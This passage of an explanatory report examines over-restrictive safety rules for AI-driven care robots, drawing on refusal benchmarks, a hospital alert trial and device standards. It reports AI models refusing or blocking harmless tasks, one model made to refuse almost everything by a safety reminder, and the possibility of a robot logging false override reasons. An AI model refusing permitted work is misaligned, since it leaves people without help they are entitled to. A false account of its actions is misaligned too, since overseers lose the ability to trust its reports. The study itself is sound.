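Not all of the undone tasks were refusals, since in 37% of them the robot had first failed at a skill, for example because an object was out of reach. If such failures were equally common for all six models, they would account for 5 to 6 percentage points of each figure in the first column, leaving GPT-6 Astra at about 22%. Most of the remaining cases for the GPT models came from a few laboratory tasks in which the robot stopped to ask where to pour a harmless liquid, which is a minor problem if someone is there to answer.

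### Abstaining and asking

In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) tested whether models hold back when an instruction makes no sense in the scene, such as a request for a rubber duck when there isn't one. The best of six models held back on 39.0% of 6,069 instructions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model built for planning robot tasks, did so on 16.5%.

Adding a written policy on when to abstain raised that model's abstention rate from 18.2% to 90.8% on a subset of 1,000 instructions. But every instruction in the test called for abstaining, so a policy that made the robot abstain from everything would have scored 100%.

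Nakao and Takemoto changed the prompts of the 17 models with the most violations by adding a general reminder to behave responsibly. The average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. Most of the models refused harmless instructions about as often as before, but one small medical model went from refusing 7.0% of them to refusing 96.3%. Without the harmless instructions, the researchers could not have seen that the reminder had made this model useless.

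The Empathic Ethical Disobedience benchmark, which Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, introduced, scores both kinds of error in a simulation. The robot can comply, refuse in several styles, ask for clarification or propose an alternative. *Precision*, *P*, is the share of its refusals that were justified. *Recall*, *R*, is the share of commands warranting refusal that it did refuse. The benchmark combines them as

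F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A robot with all of these options refused 14.2 times per episode and had an F1 score of 0.81. A robot that could not ask or propose alternatives refused almost as often, 13.0 times per episode, but was much worse at choosing what to refuse, with an F1 score of 0.46.

F1 does not count the safe commands that a robot carries out. If half of all commands warrant refusal, a robot that refuses everything still has an F1 score of 0.67, with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Developers should therefore also report the false-refusal rate.

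In a related survey, 54 people gave far higher trust ratings to robots that refused requests than to robots that complied. But all ten scenarios involved risky requests, so the ratings don't show how people would feel about a robot that refused safe ones.

### Choosing between acting, asking and refusing

Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, describes a checker that chooses between acting, asking and refusing by comparing the costs of mistakes. Carrying out an unsafe instruction costs 20, refusing a clear one costs 4 and asking a needless question costs 1. Asking about an unsafe instruction costs 2, because a person who insists may lead the robot to act. Let *p* be the probability that an instruction is clear and safe, and suppose that it is otherwise unsafe. The expected costs are:

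- **Act:** 20(1 − *p*)
- **Ask:** *p* + 2(1 − *p*)
- **Refuse:** 4*p*

Acting has the lowest expected loss when *p* is above 18/19, or about 95%. Refusing has the lowest when *p* is below 40%, and asking has the lowest in between.

In tests on written instructions with three small language models, this checker let through none of 142 unsafe instructions. A simpler version asked the model about each instruction ten times and counted the votes. With two of six model set-ups, this version never let the robot carry out a clear instruction. This can happen if the model is right only 90% of the time when all ten votes agree, because 90% is below the threshold and even a unanimous vote is not enough. With those set-ups, the simpler version would also let through no unsafe instructions.

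The penalties for acting and refusing should depend on the action. If a resident is unconscious and nobody else is there, nobody can answer a question, so asking has the same effect as refusing. With Derner's penalties, the robot would call for help only if it were more than 83% sure that the call was right. If missing a needed call is ten times as bad as making an unneeded one, the threshold should be 1/11, or about 9%.

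### Checkers that block safe plans

*SafeMind* (2025) tested a system that checks the task, the plan and the individual actions against a store of safety knowledge. The system followed the safety constraints in 71.9% of cases on average, compared with 37.2% for GPT-4o alone. On safe instructions that had a dangerous counterpart, its success rate was 87.4%, compared with 92.6% for GPT-4o alone. On safe scenes that had a hazardous counterpart, both succeeded 97.7% of the time.

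False blocking may explain some of the five-point drop, but the system with checks also plans differently from GPT-4o alone. False blocking may also have occurred in the hazardous scenes, where the system avoided harm in 72.8% of cases but both avoided harm and finished the job in only 59.8%. In the 13% that make up the difference, it stayed safe without doing what the user had asked, although the benchmark treats these instructions as possible to carry out safely.

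These are success rates for whole tasks and do not show how often the checks blocked a safe step. That rate matters because errors accumulate over a long task. Suppose a checker wrongly blocks 5% of safe steps, each block ends the task, and the errors are independent. The chance of completing 20 steps is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

so only about 36% of 20-step tasks finish.

| Safe steps wrongly blocked | 4-step tasks that finish | 20-step tasks that finish | 50-step tasks that finish |
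|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 36% | 8% |
| 1% | 96% | 82% | 61% |
| 0.25% | 99% | 95% | 88% |

Short tests can make a checker look much better than it would be in use. Nakao and Takemoto designed their harmless instructions to take one to four actions, but helping someone out of bed and into the kitchen could easily take 20.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A checker might block the same step every time, such as opening the medicine cabinet. Every task would then finish except those that include that step. The overall completion rate could be well above 36% even though one required action was impossible, so testers should report the rate for each required action separately.

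If a checker wrongly blocks 5% of safe steps and its errors are independent, checking each blocked step a second time would cut that rate to 0.25%, and 95% of 20-step tasks would finish. But unsafe steps would also get a second chance to pass. If each check misses 5% of them, nearly 10% would get through. A second check also doesn't help with a safe step that the checker always blocks.

### Refusing too little and too much

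Most of the models in these tests refused too little. More than half of the 72 models in the patient-room study had violation rates above 50%, and models in the physical trials rarely refused anything but the most obvious tasks. Adding restrictions is probably the right response for many of these models.

But one model can have both faults. In RoboHarm, GPT-6 Astra attempted 97 of 100 dangerous tasks. In Alt's tests, it acted unsafely in at most 10% of hazardous episodes and left 28% of harmless tasks undone. Among other differences, Alt gave the models ready-made skills, as well as labels or records that revealed some of the hazards, while in RoboHarm Astra had to work from camera images and command arm positions. A general instruction to be more careful could therefore make Astra decline more harmless laboratory work without helping it recognize a dangerous can on a burner.

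Some safety measures increase false refusals, and others do not. The refusal training in *HazardArena* nearly eliminated unsafe completions without reducing success on safe tasks, whereas the reminder in the patient-room study made one model refuse almost everything. Developers can't tell in advance which will happen, so they should repeat the matched safe tasks after adding each restriction. For a care robot, those tasks should include every required action from start to finish, including calling for help when a resident does not respond.

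## A hospital alert that delayed needed treatment

The reports on Waymo's stalled taxis could not show how many crashes the confirmation check had prevented, because they did not compare the taxis with similar cars that drove without it. A hospital can make that comparison by restricting only some of its staff. In 2006, Brian Strom and his team at the University of Pennsylvania did this with a computer alert that blocked a risky pair of drugs. They stopped the trial early after four patients went without drugs they needed or waited days for them.

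### An alert that was almost a hard stop

Warfarin prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is an antibiotic. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Some patients still need both, including some people with HIV. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, reported that about 300 patients a year received the combination at the two hospitals.

Pharmacists there already phoned prescribers to warn them about the risk, but some prescribers still ordered the two drugs together, so Strom's team wanted something stronger. A *soft stop* is an alert that users can dismiss before carrying on. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) defines a *hard stop* as an alert that either prevents an action or lets the user proceed only if a third party overrides it.

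*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes two ways prescribers could get around the Pennsylvania alert, which is why it was only "nearly" hard. They could phone the pharmacist, or they could enter in the alert window that the antibiotic was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that is dangerous for people with weak immune systems. Prescribers used the second option for only seven alerts.

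A check for over-restriction would have passed this alert, since an order could always go through after a phone call. But a careful reader could have found weaknesses in the wording. It mentioned only the phone call, and it allowed an exception only for an urgent need for the antibiotic. If a patient was already taking the antibiotic and a doctor ordered warfarin, the alert's instruction was to stop the antibiotic, whether or not the patient still needed it. For a patient who needed both drugs, the advice therefore depended on which one the doctor had ordered first.

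### What the trial found

The researchers randomly divided the clinicians into a group that received the alert and a control group that continued to get the usual phone calls from pharmacists. The analysis covered 1,971 clinicians, nearly all of them doctors in training.

| | Nearly hard stop | Phone call from a pharmacist |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 985 | 986 |
| Clinicians who ordered the combination | 55 | 45 |
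| Patients involved | 52 | 44 |
| Alerts that fired, or would have fired | 194 | 148 |
| Orders not repeated within 10 minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |

With the alert, the share of orders that clinicians repeated fell by about half, from 86.5% to 42.8%. This large effect was greatest in the first three months and then steadily declined. Strom and Schinnar write that clinicians who saw the alert were 88% less likely to reorder the drug, but 88% is the fall in the odds.

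The researchers counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes. This measure does not distinguish between a doctor who gave up a dangerous order and one who forgot about a necessary order. It would have counted the alert as successful even if it made a patient wait three days for a drug.

The measure may also have missed some successes. HealthExec's *AIM Feature* reports that 78 of the 83 repeat orders in the alert group were for warfarin. Some of those doctors may have followed the alert by stopping the antibiotic first.

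### The four patients

The team also looked every month for treatment that the alert had delayed or stopped by mistake. They found four cases:

- One patient received the antibiotic three days late.
- A critically ill patient did not receive the antibiotic as a preventive treatment.
- One patient received warfarin one day late.
- Another received warfarin three days late.

The patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. In International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, Strom suggests that the prescribers probably got distracted partway through and never phoned the pharmacist. If so, the block delayed treatment because it added a second step that was easy to forget.

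David Bates, who wrote an editorial accompanying the trial, was most worried about delays in giving the antibiotic because it is the best drug for some serious infections. He judged that delaying treatment for patients with these infections was riskier than giving them the two drugs together.

The university's ethics board originally objected to the trial because it was so sure the alert would work that it thought withholding it from the control group might be unethical. It approved the trial on condition that the researchers monitor it monthly and, according to HealthExec, end it early if patients were getting hurt. The board halted the trial on 13 February 2007, about six months into the planned seven months. When the results came out in 2010, the hospitals were again using phone calls from pharmacists.

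### How strong the evidence is

Because the researchers assigned clinicians at random, the alert very likely caused the difference in ordering. They also looked for harm from the alert during the trial, which the ethics board had the power to stop.

But the trial did not count the bleeding that the alert prevented, so Strom and Schinnar acknowledge that it is unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harms. The four delays also lack a proper comparison, because the team counted only problems that were likely or definitely related to the alert, and their summary gives no count of similar delays in the control group.

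A rough calculation shows what is missing. If clinicians who saw the alert had behaved like the control group, they would have dropped about 26 of the 194 orders. They actually dropped 111, or 85 more. Let *b* be the chance that dropping one order prevents a serious bleed, and *d* the chance that one of the four delays causes serious harm. The alert does more good than harm if

85*b* > 4*d*, or *b* > *d*/21

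For example, if a delay has a 10% chance of causing serious harm, the alert is worthwhile when each dropped order avoids at least a 0.5% chance of a serious bleed. The trial didn't measure either chance. The figure of 85 may also be too high, because several alerts could concern the same patient.

The rate of delays is also uncertain. If all four patients were among the 52 whose orders set off the alert, the rate is about 8%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 19%.

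The hospital alert shows that an apparently sensible block can stop necessary actions in practice, even when people have a way round it. However, none of the rates above carries over to robots. A care robot would not forget a phone call because a colleague interrupted it, though its software could drop the task in other ways. The hospital patients also had nurses, doctors and pharmacists around them who could notice a missing drug within days, while a person alone on the floor may have nobody to notice.

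### What other studies measured

Reviews of other alerts find plenty of evidence that they change what clinicians do, but much less evidence about the harm they cause. Powers and colleagues reviewed 32 articles on hard stops. According to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, four of the studies compared hard stops with soft ones, and in three the hard stops worked better. None compared how often the two kinds led to adverse events. The evidence for preferring hard stops is therefore about how well they enforce a rule, and there is little evidence about whether patients do better.

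Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, reviewed 69 studies of prescribing alerts of all kinds. In 58 of them, prescribing improved. Only 11 reported what happened to patients (the abstract gives 10):

- Seven found a benefit, such as fewer falls or shorter hospital stays.
- Two found no significant effect.
- One found more infections after surgery, though its authors considered the rate acceptable.
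- One was the Pennsylvania trial.

Only two of the 69 studies reported harm or treatment delays, but this is weak reassurance because most did not report patient outcomes. Most also failed to meet the review's quality criteria.

*Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review by the US government health agency AHRQ, reaches a similar conclusion. It finds moderately strong evidence that alert systems reduce medication errors and weaker evidence that they prevent injuries from drugs. However, studies generally measured benefits and harms separately and in different settings, so the net benefit is hard to estimate. The review also excluded nursing homes, which are closer to the places where care robots would work.

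### Dose limits in infusion pumps

Hospitals manage thousands of limits over several years for infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's vein at a programmed rate. They store these limits in a *drug library*. *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* explains that the library can set standard concentrations, safe dose ranges and durations for the drugs the hospital considers most important.

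If a nurse programs a dose beyond a *soft limit*, the pump shows a warning that the nurse can override. If the dose is beyond a *hard limit*, the nurse has to enter a different dose or stop using the limit software. Some pumps also warn about any single rate change above a set percentage. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. All the researchers worked for Baxter, a medical-device company.

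| Alert | Alerts per 100 infusions using the limits | Share that staff overrode |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 2.5 | Override not possible |
| Soft limit | 10.6 | 92.9% |
| Large change of rate | 20.3 | 97.8% |

Hard limits accounted for 68% of what Souza and colleagues call "good catches", alerts that led staff to reprogram the pump. This is partly because every attempt to exceed a hard limit counted as a good catch, even if the limit was too tight and blocked a dose that a patient needed. The 10-minute measure in the Pennsylvania trial has the same flaw. The data did not include the reasons for overrides or any harm to patients.

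### Setting a limit and finding out that it is wrong

Hospitals can test dose limits before using them. In *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management*, researchers at a newborn intensive-care unit turned the unit's medication error reports into test cases for its drug library. They also found that a published formula for setting soft upper limits in children's intensive care seemed to work for newborns.

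Error reports are a good source of doses that a limit should stop. To find limits that are too tight, a hospital would also need test cases with unusual but correct doses, such as a high dose for a patient who has built up a tolerance. These doses correspond to the required actions used to check whether a robot's safety rules are too strict.

Once the pumps are in use, the hospital can find other problems in the override log. Suppose the soft limit for a sedative is 10 units an hour, and 180 of 200 warnings are for rates between 10 and 12. If staff override nearly all of those 180 and a pharmacist confirms that the doses were appropriate, the hospital could raise the limit to 12 and remove 90% of the warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* suggests that studying overrides can also show which hard alerts to soften and which alerts to turn off.

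The pharmacist's check matters because staff can have a high override rate whether or not they read the warnings. Suppose 20 of 1,000 warnings are important and staff override 93% of the total. If they override without reading, which is what people usually mean by *alert fatigue*, they will dismiss about 19 of the important ones. They could also heed all 20 at the same override rate if they read each warning and choose well.

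*Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found that only one of 22 systematic reviews defined how to measure alert fatigue, and only three reported whether overrides were appropriate. It recommends looking for a significant and lasting fall in appropriate responses. The declining effect of the Pennsylvania alert might be a sign of fatigue, but the trial did not record whether each response was appropriate.

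A hard limit is harder to check this way because it leaves no overrides to study. A hospital has to look for indirect signs, such as a nurse turning off the limit software soon after a blocked attempt. In *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*, the log showed that staff ran 11–16% of infusions without the limits. The researchers had to talk to staff to learn that the drug library did not include many of the fluids the unit used.

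### Overrides when nobody is there

Hospital practice suggests that a system should let users override a block and should record their reasons. The *Pneumocystis* exception comes close to this, because a prescriber who gave a medical reason could proceed without waiting for anyone else.

On its own, this works poorly for a robot with no clinician present. An unconscious resident cannot override anything, and a remote worker may take too long to answer, as Waymo's did. People would need to write the robot's exceptions in advance and base each one on evidence its sensors can collect. For an emergency call, the recorded reason might be that the person was on the floor and did not answer two questions within 30 seconds. The care robot's revised consent rule already contains such an exception.

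The exception should depend on how easily people can undo the action. An ambulance crew can turn back if the resident turns out to be fine, but nobody can take back a drug the resident has swallowed. If a rule stops the robot from giving medicine and nobody answers, the robot should keep trying to reach a carer.

Having to phone the pharmacy discourages busy doctors from overriding the alert casually. The inconvenience wouldn't deter a robot, so the call would only add delay.

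Recorded reasons can be false. TechTarget describes a study in which researchers suspected that staff were entering incorrect data to avoid a hard stop. A robot run by an AI model might also give a false reason, so its log should include the sensor readings the reason relies on.

To test the override, developers could trigger every block that might affect a required action while nobody answers the robot. The robot passes if it acts or reaches someone who can help before the deadline, and if its log contains the correct reason.

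### Reviewing what the robot did not do

A routine review of blocked actions suits a robot working alone better, because the reviewers don't have to be present when an action is blocked. The Pennsylvania team found the four delays by looking for them every month, and would have missed all four if they had looked only at whether clinicians obeyed the alert.

Reviewers of a robot's log need to know which action the robot attempted, what stopped it, and what happened afterward. Recording this takes planning. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* reports a pilot trial, run from August 2022 to April 2023, that had trouble capturing data about its alerts. In the trial, 16 of 243 alerts were false because the patient data were incomplete.

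Without a clinician, the outcome of a block is the hardest part to record. A hospital has test results and nurses' notes, but a robot in a private home may have only its own sensors. Someone would have to phone the resident or a carer after each serious block, and residents would have to agree to this use of their data. Reviewers should also examine some blocks that look successful, because these could include the robot's equivalent of a forgotten order.

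Serious blocks will be rare in any one home, so developers would need to combine records from many robots. A review can lead to a better rule for the next person who falls, but it comes too late for the person it concerns, so the robot still needs an exception that works at the time.

The review will miss failures that occur before any rule is applied. If the robot does not detect a fall, it does not try to call for help, so its log contains no blocked call. Comparing the log with an independent record, such as calls from a wearable alarm or carers' notes, would reveal some of these cases.

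Developers can test the review itself by planting a few blocks in simulated records and measuring how many the reviewers find, and how quickly.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

The Pennsylvania trial had monitoring and a condition for stopping early, but the published accounts do not specify how many delays or injuries would trigger it. The ethics board judged the four cases after seeing them, and stopped the trial even though nobody had found an injury from the delays.

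Before the first robot in a trial enters a home, it would be better to write down a specific rule for when to pause the trial. For example, the trial could pause if any safety rule delays a needed emergency call by more than four minutes, even if the resident is unharmed. Fixing the pausing rule in advance makes it harder for a company to explain away a bad case later. The number of failures a trial can tolerate depends on the formal acceptance thresholds its developers choose.

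The people running the trial also have to decide what the pause will switch off. This was simple in Pennsylvania because the trial team could remove the alert and leave pharmacists to phone prescribers as before. Switching off a care robot could leave a resident without help. If the consent rule caused the delay, the developers might suspend only that rule, after checking that the robot stays safe without it. If they have to withdraw the robot, they need a replacement ready, such as a carer's visits and a wearable alarm.

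A halting rule can work without a clinician in the home if someone elsewhere receives the evidence in time. A robot could report each delayed call automatically, but it cannot be the only source because it might lose its connection or miss a fall. Before the trial, the team could simulate a late call and a robot that stops reporting, then measure how long it takes to pause the trial and get replacement care to the resident.

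## Acceptance criteria from device engineering and medicine, applied to a care robot

Before they start trials of a care robot, its developers have to decide how many blocked actions are too many. Device engineers and doctors face similar decisions, and some of their methods treat a failure to act as a hazard in itself.

### Essential performance

IEC 60601-1, the main international safety standard for electrical medical equipment, covers *basic safety* and *essential performance*. Basic safety concerns harm that the equipment causes directly, such as an electric shock. Essential performance is a clinical function whose loss, beyond limits the manufacturer specifies, would create an unacceptable risk. *Functional safety*, by the German consultancy Johner Institute, gives the example of a heart-lung machine that does not pump blood at the specified rate.

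*Electromagnetic Compatibility (EMC) of Medical Devices* (US Food and Drug Administration, 2022) explains how to identify a device's essential performance. The manufacturer lists the device's clinical functions, specifies how far each can degrade before it counts as lost, and assesses the risk of losing it. If the risk is unacceptable, the function is essential performance. By this reasoning, fetching pasta would not qualify for ALMI, but the emergency call very likely would, with its four-minute deadline as the limit.

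The FDA guidance is not binding, and it covers a narrower problem: whether radio waves, static and power surges disrupt a device. But much of its advice also applies when the disturbance is one of the robot's own rules. Under the guidance, manufacturers should write pass/fail criteria before testing, and the criteria should be quantitative, observable and specific to the function. A device may take a stated time to recover after a brief disturbance, but it must keep working during a continuous one. A one-minute ban on calling for help resembles a brief disturbance, while a ban that restarts whenever the robot detects the fall again is a continuous one.

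The FDA also recommends testing the finished product with any phones, tablets or computers that could affect the result. For a care robot, that would include the home's internet router if emergency calls go through it.

A device must also maintain its essential performance under any single fault, according to Johner Institute's *Essential performance of medical devices*. Suppose ALMI's microphone fails. Under the original consent rule, the robot cannot hear a resident agree to a call, so it is not allowed to call even if the resident is shouting for help. Under the revised rule, it hears no answer, treats the resident as unresponsive and calls. The revised rule is therefore safer both when the microphone fails and when the resident is unconscious.

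A manufacturer can also conclude that its device has no essential performance, if it justifies this with a risk analysis. The criterion therefore protects a resident only if somebody recognizes that the robot's failure to call would be dangerous.

### Weighing benefits and risks

ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Manufacturers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, reduce the risks they find, and check whether each protective measure has created new ones. If a remaining risk is too high and they cannot practicably reduce it further, they may weigh it against the device's benefits.

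The check on protective measures is the step most likely to catch a bad consent rule. Suppose the rule prevents 40 unwanted emergency calls a year across a fleet of robots but also blocks two calls that residents needed. Someone who counted only the prevented calls would consider the rule a success.

The 40 and the two also should not be added together. The FDA asks manufacturers to sort possible outcomes into deaths and serious injuries, less serious harm, and events without harm. An unwanted ambulance visit would usually belong in one of the two lower categories, but several hours on the floor could belong in the highest.

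If a small change to a rule would prevent a few missed calls, the manufacturer has to make that change before it can argue that the robot's overall benefits, such as cooking and cleaning, outweigh them.

### Limits on needless shutdowns

Chemical plants have safety systems that shut down equipment, for example by closing a valve when the pressure gets too high. A *spurious trip* is a shutdown when there was no danger. The standard for these systems, IEC 61511, requires engineers to specify the maximum allowable rate of spurious trips for each safety function (Ye, 2020, *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*).

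Lost production is only one reason for the limit. Operators who stop trusting a safety system may bypass it, as some nurses do with infusion-pump limits, and every restart is another chance for human error.

Ye also shows how the rate depends on the number of sensors that have to agree. If λ is each sensor's rate of false alarms, *T* is the repair time and β is the share of false alarms with a cause common to all the sensors, the rate for a system that needs two of three sensors to agree is

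6(1 − β)²λ²*T* + βλ

Suppose each sensor gives one false alarm a year, repairs take 24 hours and β is 5%.

| Sensors needed for a shutdown | Spurious trips per year |
|---|---|
| The only sensor | 1 |
| Either of two | 2 |
| Both of two | About 0.05 |
| Any two of three | About 0.06 |

Requiring both of two sensors has a drawback, because one dead sensor then prevents a necessary shutdown. Two of three avoids this.

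The same arithmetic applies to software checkers that can block a robot's action. If any one of three checkers can veto an emergency call, needless vetoes are about three times as common as with one checker. Requiring two to agree would make needless vetoes much rarer, but only if the checkers make different mistakes. Most of the remaining trips in the two-of-three system come from common-cause failures, and three checkers that run on the same AI model would probably share most of their errors.

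A needless shutdown leaves a chemical plant in a safe state, so engineers classify the faults that cause it as "safe failures". But when a resident is unconscious and a safety rule needlessly stops a care robot from calling for help, the resident remains in danger. The robot's developers should borrow the requirement to set a maximum rate for needless stops, but classify them as dangerous failures.

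### The standard for personal care robots

The robot standard closest to ALMI is ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014). It covers mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist a person and robots that carry people, but not robots that are medical devices.

One of its clauses is titled "Hazards due to incorrect autonomous decisions and actions", according to the contents list from SFS, Finland's standards body. A decision not to call for help could reasonably count as incorrect. But the examples in BSI's *A guide to the British Standard for personal care robots* concern actions that could hurt someone, such as moving off before a passenger is properly seated.

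ISO is preparing a revision to replace the 2014 edition of the standard. *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a draft for comment, extends the standard to professional service robots, adds cybersecurity and the use of lifts, and drops the clauses on carrying people. It keeps a clause on autonomous decisions, which includes a part on verification. ISO registered a final draft on 24 July 2025, according to DPS, Albania's standards body. ISO lists this draft as being in the approval phase.

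ZDNet Korea (2026) reports that a separate standard for robots that have to balance to stay upright is due around May 2028. It will address the danger of these robots falling over when they lose power, but it is for industrial robots.

None of this establishes how hard a care robot may press on a person. The 2014 edition states that no exhaustive, internationally recognized data on pain or injury limits for impacts existed at the time. According to OEM Magazine, the 2025 revision of the industrial robot standard incorporated ISO/TS 15066, the specification for factory robots that work beside people. Limits for factory workers may be too high for people with frail skin and bones. The 2024 draft tells readers to consider whether the data in some of the machinery standards it cites are suitable for elderly people and children.

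Such limits could also be too low for care. Suppose a rule allows each of a robot's two arms to press on a person with at most 200 newtons. Together the arms could support about 41 kg, so the robot could not lift most adults. Because that limit is designed for accidental contact, the developers would need a separate one for lifting, based on how the arms spread the load.

### Medical device or machine?

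Whether a care robot is legally a medical device depends mainly on what its manufacturer says it is for. EU law counts products intended to monitor or treat disease, or to compensate for an injury or disability, as medical devices. The definition in Great Britain is similar. *Borderlines with medical devices and other products in Great Britain*, guidance from the UK regulator MHRA, gives examples of products that are medical devices and products that are not. MHRA's *Assistive technology* adds fall alarms to the products that are not.

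| What the robot is sold to do | Closest MHRA example | Likely status in Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Call for help after a fall | Fall alarm | Not a medical device |
| Remind someone to take pills | Pill dispenser with reminders | Not a medical device |
| Lift a person with a disability | Patient hoist | Medical device |

ALMI fetches ingredients, gives reminders and calls for help, so a commercial version would probably count as a machine, not a medical device, unless its manufacturer claimed a medical purpose. In Great Britain, a robot that is both carries the medical device marking but must also meet machinery requirements wherever these are more specific. The MHRA warns that a product's status in another country does not decide its status in Britain.

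Calling for help may be the function whose failure would harm a resident most, but it does not by itself make the robot a medical device. The manufacturer would therefore probably follow ISO 13482 and not have to identify any essential performance.

A medical device in the EU must achieve its intended performance, and its risks must be acceptable when weighed against the benefits to patients. The manufacturer also needs clinical evidence. Machinery law mainly addresses whether the machine endangers people. A robot that never makes an emergency call would have more trouble meeting the medical device requirements than the machinery requirements.

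Machines sold in the EU before 20 January 2027 must comply with a 2006 directive, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. From that date, the new Machinery Regulation applies. It will also apply in Northern Ireland, where the EU's rules on medical devices already apply, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly paper.

The classification also affects which rules govern the robot's AI. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the EU's AI Act. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the amendment moved machinery to a part of the Act that leaves AI safeguards mostly to machinery law. The European Commission still has to specify those safeguards. AI in medical devices stays under the AI Act, according to Taylor Wessing's *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which describes the political agreement before it was adopted.

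The amended AI Act also narrows what counts as a safety function, which can determine whether an AI system must meet the Act's "high-risk" requirements. The provider must intend the system to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. AI intended solely for user assistance or convenience does not count. An emergency call feature seems to qualify if the provider presents it as protection after a fall, but this is less clear if it is one of several features of a household helper.

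### No numerical limit

No standard appears to set a numerical limit on how often safety rules may block a care robot's required actions. IEC 60601-1 leaves the limits of essential performance largely to the manufacturer, although related standards specify the essential performance of particular devices. ISO 14971 requires criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. IEC 61511 comes closest, because it requires engineers to choose a maximum rate of needless shutdowns.

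Functional safety standards limit how often a safety function may fail when it is needed. Under IEC 61508, the general standard behind IEC 61511, a function needed no more than once a year can reach the second of four safety integrity levels only if it fails on less than 1% of the occasions when it is needed. If developers classified the emergency call as a safety function, a blocked call would count as such a failure, and 1% would be a defensible starting point for the limit.

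However, the percentages are meant for random faults, such as a broken sensor. A rule that forbids calling for help when a resident is unconscious is a design mistake that blocks every such call. The standards deal with design mistakes through requirements on how engineers develop and check the system, so meeting the 1% figure would not show that the rules are right.

### The treatment threshold

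Doctors often have to decide whether to treat a patient for a disease the patient may not have. In 1975, the doctors Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how likely the disease must be for treatment to be worthwhile. A robot can use the same reasoning to decide when to call for help.

Let *p* be the probability that a person needs help, *C* the harm of calling needlessly and *M* the harm of failing to call when needed. The expected harms are:

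- **Call:** (1 − *p*)*C*
- **Don't call:** *pM*

Calling does less expected harm when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *M*)

If a missed call is 50 times as bad as a needless one, the robot should call whenever the probability that the person needs help is above 1/51, or about 2%. It should therefore call even when it is 97% sure that the person is fine.

A second paper, in 1980, added the option of a test. Doctors should do nothing when the probability of disease is very low and treat at once when it is high. In between, they should test first if the result could change the decision and the test does little harm. For a care robot, the obvious test is to ask "Are you okay?"

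Suppose 10% of the people the robot finds on the floor need help. The others may be exercising or looking for something under a chair. The shares in the table are invented.

| What the robot hears | Share of people who need help | Share of people who don't | Chance that this person needs help |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | 60% | 5% | 57% |
| "Yes, please call" | 30% | 5% | 40% |
| "No, I'm fine" | 10% | 90% | 1.2% |

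With a 2% threshold, the robot should call for help if a person does not answer, which ALMI's original rule forbade. It should also call when asked, and leave the person alone if they say no.

A low threshold produces many false alarms. At exactly 2%, there are about 50 needless calls for every necessary one. That may be reasonable for one robot, but needless calls from thousands of robots could keep ambulances from other patients, which raises *C*. The robot could first call a carer or an alarm operator, who can talk to the resident and send an ambulance if necessary. This lowers the harm of a needless call, provided somebody answers quickly.

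### Why consent is not just a cost

Suppose the robot looks after frailer people, and 20% of those it finds on the floor need help. The chance that someone who says "No, I'm fine" needs help then rises to 2.7%. That is above the threshold, so the robot should call for help even though the person objects.

Making *C* larger to allow for the person's wishes doesn't solve the problem, because a large enough medical benefit can still outweigh a refusal. Many people think that a capable adult has a right to refuse. Under the law in England and Wales, a capable adult can refuse medical treatment even if the refusal will lead to death.

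Calling for help is less intrusive than treatment, because the person can still send the ambulance crew away. But it brings strangers into their home against their wishes. It therefore seems better to use the threshold only when the person has not clearly refused or does not appear able to decide.

### When a person cannot consent

The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, presumes that every adult can make their own decisions, including unwise ones. People lack capacity for a particular decision if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to decide, weigh it or communicate a choice. The impairment can be temporary, so an unconscious person lacks capacity.

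The Act protects people who give care without consent if they have taken reasonable steps to check the person's capacity and reasonably believe that the person lacks capacity and that the care is in the person's best interests. Best interests include the person's known wishes, so carers can't simply do whatever seems medically safest.

A Council of Europe convention on biomedicine similarly says that if doctors cannot obtain consent in time in an emergency, they may immediately do what is medically necessary for the person's health. Spain, where potential users helped to define ALMI's tasks, has ratified the convention.

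An emergency call also shares health information. Data protection law in the EU and the UK normally restricts this, but allows it when necessary to protect the vital interests of someone who is physically or legally unable to consent.

ALMI's original rule was therefore stricter than the law seems to require. The law does not treat an unconscious person's silence as a refusal. When a team says the law requires a rule to block an action, someone should check whether the law contains an exception that the rule leaves out.

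The law is harder to apply when a resident with dementia says no. A diagnosis alone does not show that someone lacks capacity, and a robot is poorly placed to judge capacity. If the answer is confused, or the resident has hit their head, the robot could connect them to a person who can talk with them. If the refusal is clear, the robot could respect it, ask again after a few minutes, and call for help if the resident stops answering.

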